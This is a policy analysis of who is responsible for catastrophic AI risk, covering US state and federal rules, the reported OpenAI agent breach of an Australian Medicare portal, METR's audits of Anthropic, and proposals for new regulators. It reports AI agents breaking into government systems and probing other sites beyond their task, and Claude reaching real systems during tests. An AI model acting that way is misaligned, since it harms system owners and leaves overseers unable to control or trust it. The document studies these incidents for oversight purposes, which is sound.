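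On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the voluntary programme has become compulsory in practice. Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and argues that even a regulator that approved AI models as the FDA approves drugs would have to publish its reasoning and allow appeals. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes requiring such approval. The two sides would still disagree about how often a government should stop a model. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

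More money for testing would also make the government's judgements more credible. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its strongest models, help from its technical staff and substantial computing power. A centre with $10 million a year has good reason to accept. But if it depends on a company's staff and computers to test that company's models, it may struggle to contradict the company.

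### The states and the attempt to override them

California, New York and Illinois have taken almost the opposite approach. Their laws require developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue them for up to $1 million per violation. New York's law also creates an oversight office, and Illinois's requires yearly independent audits.

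These duties are public, and a court can decide whether a company has broken them. But the laws do not let a state halt a dangerous model. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, because it makes companies disclose their safety plans and leaves others to judge them. A developer could therefore comply by honestly publishing a weak plan and following it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that this caution partly reflects an earlier fight over a tougher California bill, after which state legislators emphasized transparency more and liability less. The US authorities with clear legal duties on frontier AI therefore lack the power to stop a model. The federal government has used that power, but it has no clear duty to do so.

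The Trump administration wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a lighter national standard. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that two attempts in Congress to override state laws had failed by the time the White House published its proposed framework in March 2026. A single standard would spare companies from complying with up to fifty different laws, but that argument is weaker for frontier models because the three states' laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements. OpenAI has endorsed these laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, although a company that expects regulation anyway has reason to support a mild version.

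If Congress removed the state laws without adding comparable federal duties, much as federal regulators did for banks before 2008, developers would no longer have to report serious incidents to the states. The Commerce secretary could still shut down a model by letter.

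## AI incidents: how a warning travelled between bodies

In June 2026, a remark from Amazon's chief executive led the US government to shut down two AI models in about a day. A week later, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the prime minister's office did not find out for three months.

The Australian case is unusually well documented because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's correspondence. On 23 November the minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order.

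### The breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

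Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived code from the site appeared to send visitors to the data without asking them to log in. But OpenAI's notice, which became public a few days later, described something more intrusive than reading an open page. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, also confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

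### Eighty-three days at OpenAI

For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded it internally by 12 August. The Hugging Face incident in July prompted the review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays the company's account and Guardian reports.

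OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give the affected agencies a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A two-line warning in August would have let Services Australia secure the portal while OpenAI worked out the details. Some checking first is reasonable, because a company that reported every odd result from billions of runs would bury agencies in false alarms, but by then this was more than one odd result among billions.

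No Australian law clearly required OpenAI to send that warning. OAIC's *Statement on MediSecure data breach* (2024) explains that Australia's data breach scheme requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act to notify the people affected. But the scheme concerns personal information, and OpenAI had found no sign that its agent had taken any. California's law requires incident reports, but those go to California.

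OpenAI also had no obvious person to write to. It emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this method unacceptable and said the company had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI had better routes, including a September meeting between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach, though it is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

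### Nine days in Canberra

The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. Services Australia's cybersecurity team checked the inbox once a day and found the message at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours later. The team began assessing it that afternoon but did not start testing whether the vulnerability was real until Monday, when its head also gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up". On Tuesday 15 September the team confirmed the vulnerability, and the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security.

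The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email, about four days after the directorate did. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for more details until 22 September, even though the email had offered a briefing. By then government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. Their worry resembles the concern with presentation that Hood describes, although a government also has good reason not to publicise a weak website before fixing it.

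| Period | Who held the information | Duty to pass it on | Was there a clear recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to about 12 August | Apparently nobody, though OpenAI had records of the agent's activity | None until someone noticed | No |
| About 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI's security team | None evident in Australian law | No, so it used a public inbox |
| 10 to 11 September | Services Australia, in an unread email | None until someone read it | The cybersecurity team, once a day |
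| 11 to 15 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | Agencies routinely report cyber incidents to the Signals Directorate | Yes |
| 15 September to about 19 September | Services Australia and the Signals Directorate | Unclear for an incident of this kind | Yes for a cyber incident, less clearly for an AI incident |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the roughly 92 days between the breach and the call to the prime minister's office, but only 29 of those 83 days came after it first had the information. The government had it for nine days. Both spent part of that time checking the finding before passing it on. Each check was sensible on its own, but the next body could not begin until the one before it had finished.

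This differs from the volunteer's dilemma because the timeline contains no sign that anyone stayed quiet in the hope that another agency would act. Services Australia had the power to fix its own portal and was already working on that. But it had no reason to see the larger problem, which was that a leading AI company's agents were breaking into websites that nobody had told them to attack. This looked like one more software flaw to a team that handles reports of them. The AI Safety Institute was better placed to see why it mattered, but was among the last to hear.

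The official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, reached a similar view. It found that the government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious cyber activity, and that they were ineffective at identifying something new. Because officials were unsure how novel the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early. The review called for technical agencies to share information with the cyber coordinator more quickly.

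Before the breach, Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* had pointed out that Australia's crisis framework assigns a leader to each type of hazard and that AI incidents do not fit neatly into any type. The nearest is a cyber incident, which covers harm to data confidentiality, and the cybersecurity minister leads the response. An agent retrieving non-public files seems to meet that definition. So this incident probably had a lead body, and the problem was that the body learned of it late.

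An earlier warning about Services Australia itself had come in 2024, when the national audit office found its arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", as GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports. The agency agreed to ten recommendations. But the auditors were mainly concerned about whether it could keep running after a major attack, and their findings do not explain why it read its tip-offs once a day.

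### Who had to explain themselves

Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He announced a taskforce and an urgent review, and said the government would take advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The government also told departments to check the security of their outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

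Parliament's joint committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October, and he apologised both for the breach and for how the company had handled it (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) relays the Guardian's report). This satisfies the first half of Bovens's definition, since OpenAI had to explain its conduct to a forum that could judge it. The consequences so far have been embarrassment and the prospect of stricter laws. In November a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he gave no direct answer.

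The review was gentler on the government than on OpenAI. PM&C led it and worked with the cyber coordinator, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, according to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*. All five were part of the chain under review. The review called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but described the government's procedures as well designed for a different kind of incident. Given how the 92 days divide, it may well be right to be harder on the company. But outsiders can judge that for themselves only because a senator obtained the emails. The government at first published the review's recommendations without the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

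The emails show the government's side almost hour by hour but very little of OpenAI's. Nobody outside the company can tell who knew about the breach between 12 August and 10 September, or whether anyone argued for reporting it sooner.

### The planned law

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and plans to legislate in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly to the government. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Companies have no new duty yet. The review recommends only that the government consider mandatory reporting within a time limit, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations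 on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets no rule or start date.

A reporting deadline would address the part of the delay that is easiest to fix. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of 12 August, Services Australia would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the breach. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident gives the company no reason to look harder for incidents, and may even discourage it from looking. The planned safety obligations could counter this if they require companies to monitor their agents in operation.

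The review also suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, for cases where a company's model does harm and the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. This directly addresses the problem of many hands, because a court would judge the company's precautions instead of looking for one person with a guilty mind. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break into anything, so a prosecutor would probably not find such a person.

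Penalties for companies will not fix problems in the government's own procedures, such as an inbox that officials read once a day or information that reaches a directorate but not the coordinator. Dividing the work between a regulator and a separate testing institute also creates another point at which a warning can stall, unless the law specifies what the institute must pass on and how fast. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people capable of testing these models would come from.

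### Other warnings from the same year

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records of web activity to trace the agents that had targeted the Medicare portal. It reported that in May and June they had also probed the Australian health statistics agency, a digital library at the University of New Mexico and a site called Data USA, according to Martin. OpenAI said that much of this overlapped with cases it was already investigating, that it had contacted the two American organisations, and that its full review would take months because it had to verify each case. In September it named four Australian agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, and it later gave notice of a sixth government site.

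Transluce's work is a small example of the redundancy Landau recommended, because it relied on evidence that did not come from OpenAI. Some of the activity Transluce found was from May. If anyone had been watching those records at the time and known whom to call, OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they reached Medicare.

Anthropic told the same parliamentary committee that it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. This may be accurate, but it is unclear who in Australia could check it until the planned regulator exists.

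These cases are known because a company searched for incidents and disclosed what it found, or because its agents left public traces. They exclude incidents that nobody noticed and warnings that reached the right person within an hour and never made the news. The cases therefore show that a warning can take months to arrive and that there can be nobody to send it to, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

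They are also a poor guide to how officials would handle a catastrophe. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, and OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no sign of access to personal data, so the staff who read it had a reason to treat it as routine. Staff would presumably not have waited over a weekend to test an email about an attack on a city's water supply. But the email would still have sat in the inbox until the next daily check, and such an attack might be over by then.

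A warning in October went better. Security researchers using AI found critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and reported them to its developers. The developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), and Information Age reports that several Australian government sites went offline for urgent patching. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks. Word of the flaws leaked early, so luck may have played a part. But the researchers knew whom to tell, the developers could repair the software, and every website owner then clearly needed to install the fixes. A company whose agent has broken into a foreign government's computer has no equivalent of PHP's developers to notify.

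## Outside auditors for AI companies: what is promised and what is known

On 29 September 2026, five days after Australia's prime minister made the Medicare breach public, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and promised to have outsiders check their safety work. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

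*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the two-page accord. First, a company monitors its models during training and deployment, checking for things like dangerous skills in hacking or biology, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

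The auditor therefore reports to directors, who can order changes, but not to a regulator. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

### Dates without penalties

On 3 December Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed a timetable with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The board review is less certain, because the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

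The timetable has no date for finishing an audit and no penalty for missing a deadline. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. The task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association. The White House has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep their promises. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, show it one model for two weeks and keep the findings private without missing any date in the timetable.

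Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. An auditor that wanted to apply the government's own standard therefore could not look it up.

In the accord's defence, Congress would probably have needed much longer than two months to set comparable deadlines. The signatories also left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. By then, the first audits might have shown which requirements are worth making compulsory.

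### What METR found at Anthropic

The best-documented outside reviews of an AI developer so far are those of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. These reviews began before the accord. METR has reviewed several of the reports Anthropic regularly publishes on whether its models could cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is not an independent opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based on the company's private version of the report.

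Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. But they thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the next model is much more capable, the main reason for calling the risk low disappears, even if the safeguards are just as good.

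Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of the report. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured and couldn't have known it.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight, so they could easily have missed a problem that the company's staff had missed or left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

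Earlier reviews had caught mistakes. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought that a survey of how people used the model, which was part of the evidence, had too small a sample and answer options that were too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's reviewers had more than the public text for the earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026): they read five passages that the company withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

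Preparing for a review can also uncover problems before the reviewers start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

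All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside evaluation partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Outside evaluators can evidently create dangers as well as find them, so somebody needs to check their work too.

### More access, more redaction

In October Anthropic began giving METR what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

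METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was based on much deeper access. It looks at how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research, which matters because dangerous abilities could arrive before safeguards are ready. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which is a reasonable safety concern but also a commercial one. METR was at least able to disclose that it had left evidence out and whether its findings depended on it.

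A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The private report was again less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), compares the two. In public, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The numerical difference is trivial, but "not yet" implies a margin that the private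 report did not support.

METR published its whole review in October, when it had limited access. In November it had far more access, but readers got its conclusion without most of the evidence. When an auditor can't publish much of what it learns, the public has to rely more on the auditor's independence.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

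METR's published criticism counts against the claim that it is too close to Anthropic to be useful. But all of these reviews agreed that the risk was low, so none gave Anthropic a reason to stop anything. A harder test would be a review that found the risk high just before an important release. Amodei's comparison with banking is weakest in that situation, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

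### What an audit should cover

The accord does not specify what an adequate audit involves. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) makes a partial proposal. It argues that, at least for misalignment, assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing a single model at its release. A model can cause harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and a review tied to the release would come too late.

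In a trial of outside auditing, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. Because of the breadth of the exercise and the access it received, METR could reach a conclusion about the level of risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

Deciding when to audit and how widely does not settle how much evidence is enough. Two accounting firms that audit the same company apply the same published rules, so a large disagreement suggests that one of them made a mistake. AI auditors have no comparable rulebook to settle a disagreement about whether a model is safe. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Evaluators have started to organise, and METR's *February 2026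 progress report* (2026) mentions that METR helped launch an AI Evaluator Forum. For now, Anthropic sets its own criteria for evaluators, including expertise and having no equity in the company.

### Could investors enforce the accord?

Members of the task force expect securities law to supply the consequences that the accord lacks. Under the main US rule against securities fraud, investors can sue if a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important and they lost money as a result.

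An audit could help shareholders by showing what executives knew. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026) describes a case against the former chief executive of a medical technology company that had shipped orders early to meet revenue targets. The court ruled largely for the SEC because the executive knew about the practice and its risks, and investors had not been adequately told. Suppose an auditor warns a board committee that an AI company's monitoring misses half of its agents' attempted break-ins, and a month later the company tells investors that the monitoring is reliable. If an agent then disables a hospital network and the share price collapses, shareholders would have a strong case, with the audit report as their main evidence.

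The argument is weaker if the company says nothing. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors cannot sue under this rule over silence alone, only over false or misleading statements. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to publish less about safety.

Misleading the public about safety does not always hurt investors. Even if a court found Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" misleading, a shareholder would struggle to show a loss, because faster research usually raises a company's value. The hospital's patients, unless they owned shares, would have to sue for negligence or under some other law, and after a catastrophe the damage could far exceed what the company could pay.

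The SEC can bring a case without showing that investors lost money. However, the lawyer Gerald Hodgkins writes that its enforcement has declined drastically as it has put fraud ahead of technical violations (*SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*). Lying to investors about safety would still be fraud, so the decline may matter less for the worst cases. The SEC has also created a unit for misconduct in accounting and auditing, but expertise in company accounts is of little use for judging whether an AI company's monitoring works.

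The task force has a better argument about boards, though it rests mainly on company law. In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee the safety of the 737 MAX, partly because the board had no committee responsible for it. The case settled for $237.5 million. Ignoring an auditor's warning would leave directors in a worse position than never having asked for one, so the accord's board committees could make a difference. But the settlement went to Boeing, on whose behalf the shareholders had sued, not to the victims' families.

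### The conditions from finance and aviation

The failures of credit ratings and of the 737 MAX's certification suggest five conditions for relying on a private assessor. The table compares these conditions with the accord and with METR's work at Anthropic as of early December 2026.

| Condition | Auditors under the accord | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor does not depend on the company for money | Unknown, though "hire" suggests that the company pays | Apparently met, since METR raises money from donors |
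| Someone other than the company picks the auditor | Unmet | Unmet |
| A public authority can check the auditor's work | Unmet in the United States | Unmet in the United States |
| The auditor is liable for careless work | Unknown | Unknown |
| Someone examines the whole | Unknown | Partly met |

A company's power to choose its auditor may matter more than the fee it pays. It can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, as banks did with rating agencies, and even a nonprofit that takes no fee could lose its access. At Anthropic, a possible remedy is the trust that helps choose the company's directors, which can also request an outside review of the risk report. The trust had not done so when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about the August report (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

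No American agency has a clear right to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment. The EU's AI Office has the power to demand documents, so it might be able to check an auditor's conclusions against the underlying evidence. Without such a check, the public could be unable to tell a careful audit from a careless one for years. Liability would also be hard to establish, because a court would have no accepted standard for deciding whether an auditor had been careless.

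The last condition would be hard to meet even with excellent auditors. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so somebody will have to combine the different evaluators' findings. Six auditors could each examine one company thoroughly and still miss a danger that arises when two companies' agents work together. METR's pilot at four companies came closest to covering such dangers. But if all six companies hired METR, a problem that METR tends to overlook could go unnoticed at all of them.

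## Proposals for giving catastrophic AI risk an owner

Hiring an auditor does not give anyone the duty and the power to stop a dangerous model. Some proposals would create a new body for that job, while others would divide it more carefully among existing organisations.

### A new agency

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US Congress should create an expert technology agency. They compare current policy to software full of hasty patches, because the government keeps stretching laws written for other purposes, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic. The agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency. It would also promote competition and protect personal data, because AI companies depend on data and cloud services that Congress never properly regulated.

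Such an agency could cover risks that existing bodies miss, since Congress would write its mandate with AI in mind. That mandate would be hollow unless the law also let the agency inspect and delay models. The breadth of the job would be a weakness, because privacy complaints would arrive every week while a catastrophe might never come. Staff would tend to neglect catastrophic risk unless a separate division worked only on that. The technology writer Ben Lorica also expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier systems (Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*). The example of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that a government can recruit such people if it is willing to pay for them.

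If the new agency absorbed parts of older ones, it would also face the problems of a merger. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress combined 22 agencies with about 180,000 employees into the Department of Homeland Security. The planning was hasty. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Homeland Security Hash* recounts that the planners considered adding a nuclear research laboratory that one of them had chosen by phoning a friend to ask which might fit.

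In March 2025 GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security had had problems with its computer systems and financial management since it opened in 2003. The department had also not fully addressed 36 recommendations that could reduce fragmentation, duplication and overlap. The merger that created it was meant to bring scattered work together, but much of that work was still fragmented 22 years later. Freeman and Rossi (2012) explain in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that this can happen because a merger turns a coordination problem between agencies into one inside an agency.

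Other evaluations disagree about how badly the merger went. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *The Disaster after 9/11*, called the reorganisation a failure and blamed much of it on centralised control. But most of the leaders interviewed for a study summarised by FedSmith (2011) thought that creating the department had been right, though they described overlapping missions and confused roles. The merger also had at least one unexpected benefit. *The Political Economy of FEMA* found that after the disaster relief agency joined the department, states represented on its congressional oversight committees no longer received more disaster spending, although states that mattered politically to the president still got more disaster declarations.

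Homeland Security is a harsh comparison, since an AI agency might have a few hundred specialists. The haste of the Homeland Security merger is the more relevant warning. Freeman and Rossi think the merger was politically possible only because of the national emergency, and Congress might also create an AI agency during an emergency, when it would be least able to design one well. A president could start earlier through an internal reorganisation, which is how Richard Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970. But the EPA's legal powers came from Congress, and an AI agency's would have to as well.

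### An industry-run regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organization that oversees American brokers under SEC supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes how it would work. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and would later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

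Having one body review every new frontier model would reduce the problem of overlapping bodies with no leader. Industry money could also pay for experts that a small government centre cannot afford. The danger is delegating this work without oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the funding to that of the credit rating agencies. FINRA protects against this with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, though the public members' interests can shift over time. The Council would also bar AI companies from funding efforts to define what counts as safe, but let them pay for shared testing tools.

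Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it has nearly a century of securities law to rely on, enforcing laws that Congress passed under the SEC's approval. Even so, they quote the advocacy group Better Markets as finding "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately. Congress could give the new AI body a legal basis by passing an AI safety law when it sets the body up, but the body would still need a competent supervisor. The SEC could check its accounts and procedures, but would have trouble telling whether a reassuring test of a model's biological knowledge was reliable.

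Like other reviews tied to a model's release, this one would miss models that a company used only for its own research.

### Lead agencies and binding agreements

Governments could instead keep the existing bodies and name one to lead on each danger. The United States does this for critical infrastructure. The EPA leads for water systems, for example, and the Treasury for finance. As Mengesha describes, each sector's lead agency brings owners and operators together through permanent channels for sharing information.

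For AI, one agency might lead on hacking and another on biological weapons. This is the most direct way to fix overlap in which no agency leads, but the dangers cross categories. Mengesha mentions cyberattacks that spread into the safety systems of biological laboratories. In the water-plant case, the lead agency for water would understand the pumps, while the lead agency for hacking would understand the model. It might help to make the first lead agency that hears of a danger responsible for it until another accepts it in writing.

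Naming a lead agency may achieve little by itself. In 2005 Congress was frustrated by slow approvals for power lines across federal land and told the Department of Energy to coordinate them. The next year the department and eight other agencies signed an agreement confirming its lead role. Freeman and Rossi report that this had little effect, and applicants still dealt with one agency after another. In 2009 the agencies signed a new agreement with clear timelines and a single set of records. For lines on federal land, it gave the lead to the departments that managed most of that land. The Department of Energy apparently had too little control over the decisions it was coordinating. By the same logic, the lead agency for dangerous AI models should be one with the power to stop them.

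Courts generally cannot enforce agreements between agencies, and an agency that objects to one can block it by refusing to cooperate. Having many agreements doesn't help much either. By 2010, American food safety involved more than 15 federal agencies and 71 agreements between them, and the Government Accountability Office had recently found the oversight inconsistent and the coordination ineffective.

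Joint rules are firmer because they legally bind each agency. Freeman and Rossi's main example is a 2010 rule on cars by the EPA and the highway safety agency. Carmakers had faced separate federal standards for fuel economy and greenhouse gases, plus California's. Staff from the two agencies met regularly, often daily, and revised their forecasts using shared data. They also settled awkward differences, such as whether a company could pay a fine instead of complying.

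Conditions for the joint car rule were unusually favourable, since the president wanted it and the industry stood to gain from a single standard. Agencies start most joint policymaking voluntarily, according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, so such work is least likely where each agency would rather leave the task to another. The car rule took about a year, which is far too slow for responding to a warning but quick enough for deciding in advance who must respond.

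Congress can also make it harder for one agency to ignore another. Under pesticide law, the EPA must publish its response if the agriculture or health secretary comments on a planned rule in time. Hydropower law is stricter, requiring the licensing agency to adopt other agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with its legal duties and publishes the basis for that finding. A similar law could require the deciding agency to follow a testing institute's advice to delay a model unless the agency published its reasons for rejecting that advice. The institute would then have much more influence over releases, even without the power to stop them itself.

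*Congress's Agency Coordination* (Shah, 2018) warns that coordination required by law may make it unclear who in the executive branch is accountable, especially when several agencies must decide together. The hydropower approach mostly avoids this risk because one agency still makes the decision and has to defend it.

### Plans filed in advance

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would make organisations commit to a response before a crisis. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The public authority running the registry would compare the plans and look for gaps.

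If the four bodies in the water-plant case had filed plans, a reviewer might have seen that each expected another to raise the alarm. The registry could therefore expose leaderless overlap in time to fix it. It could also expose a hollow mandate, if a reviewer found that an agency had promised to halt a model but had no power to do so.

Organisations that filed good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing resources. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they failed to act. A bond could work for companies, but it makes less sense for government agencies because forfeiting it would only move public money around. A minister or legislature would have to impose some other consequence on agencies.

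Nobody has tried the registry for AI, and Mengesha lists several ways it could fail. The panel could choose the wrong scenarios or give in to industry pressure to leave out inconvenient dangers. Organisations could file impressive plans they did not intend to follow, and everyone could feel safer than they should. Mengesha replies that it is better to start with an imperfect system than to wait for a perfect one, and that a basic version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. The exercises seem essential, since they are the easiest way to discover practical flaws in a plan, such as urgent warnings going to an inbox that is checked only once a day.

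Warnings can also stall inside a company. The US standards institute NIST publishes a voluntary framework that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies instead divide their work among units such as model development, testing and cybersecurity, so a task in the framework may not be any unit's responsibility. If the model then causes harm, both testers and developers can deny responsibility, the testers because they did not build it and the developers because checking it was someone else's job.

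Joint accountability agreements would assign every safety duty to a particular unit and set rules for monitoring and penalties for a breach. At Boeing, such an agreement might have made someone responsible for assessing MCAS as a whole. These agreements could also prevent some unchecked delegation by stating who must check work one unit passes to another.

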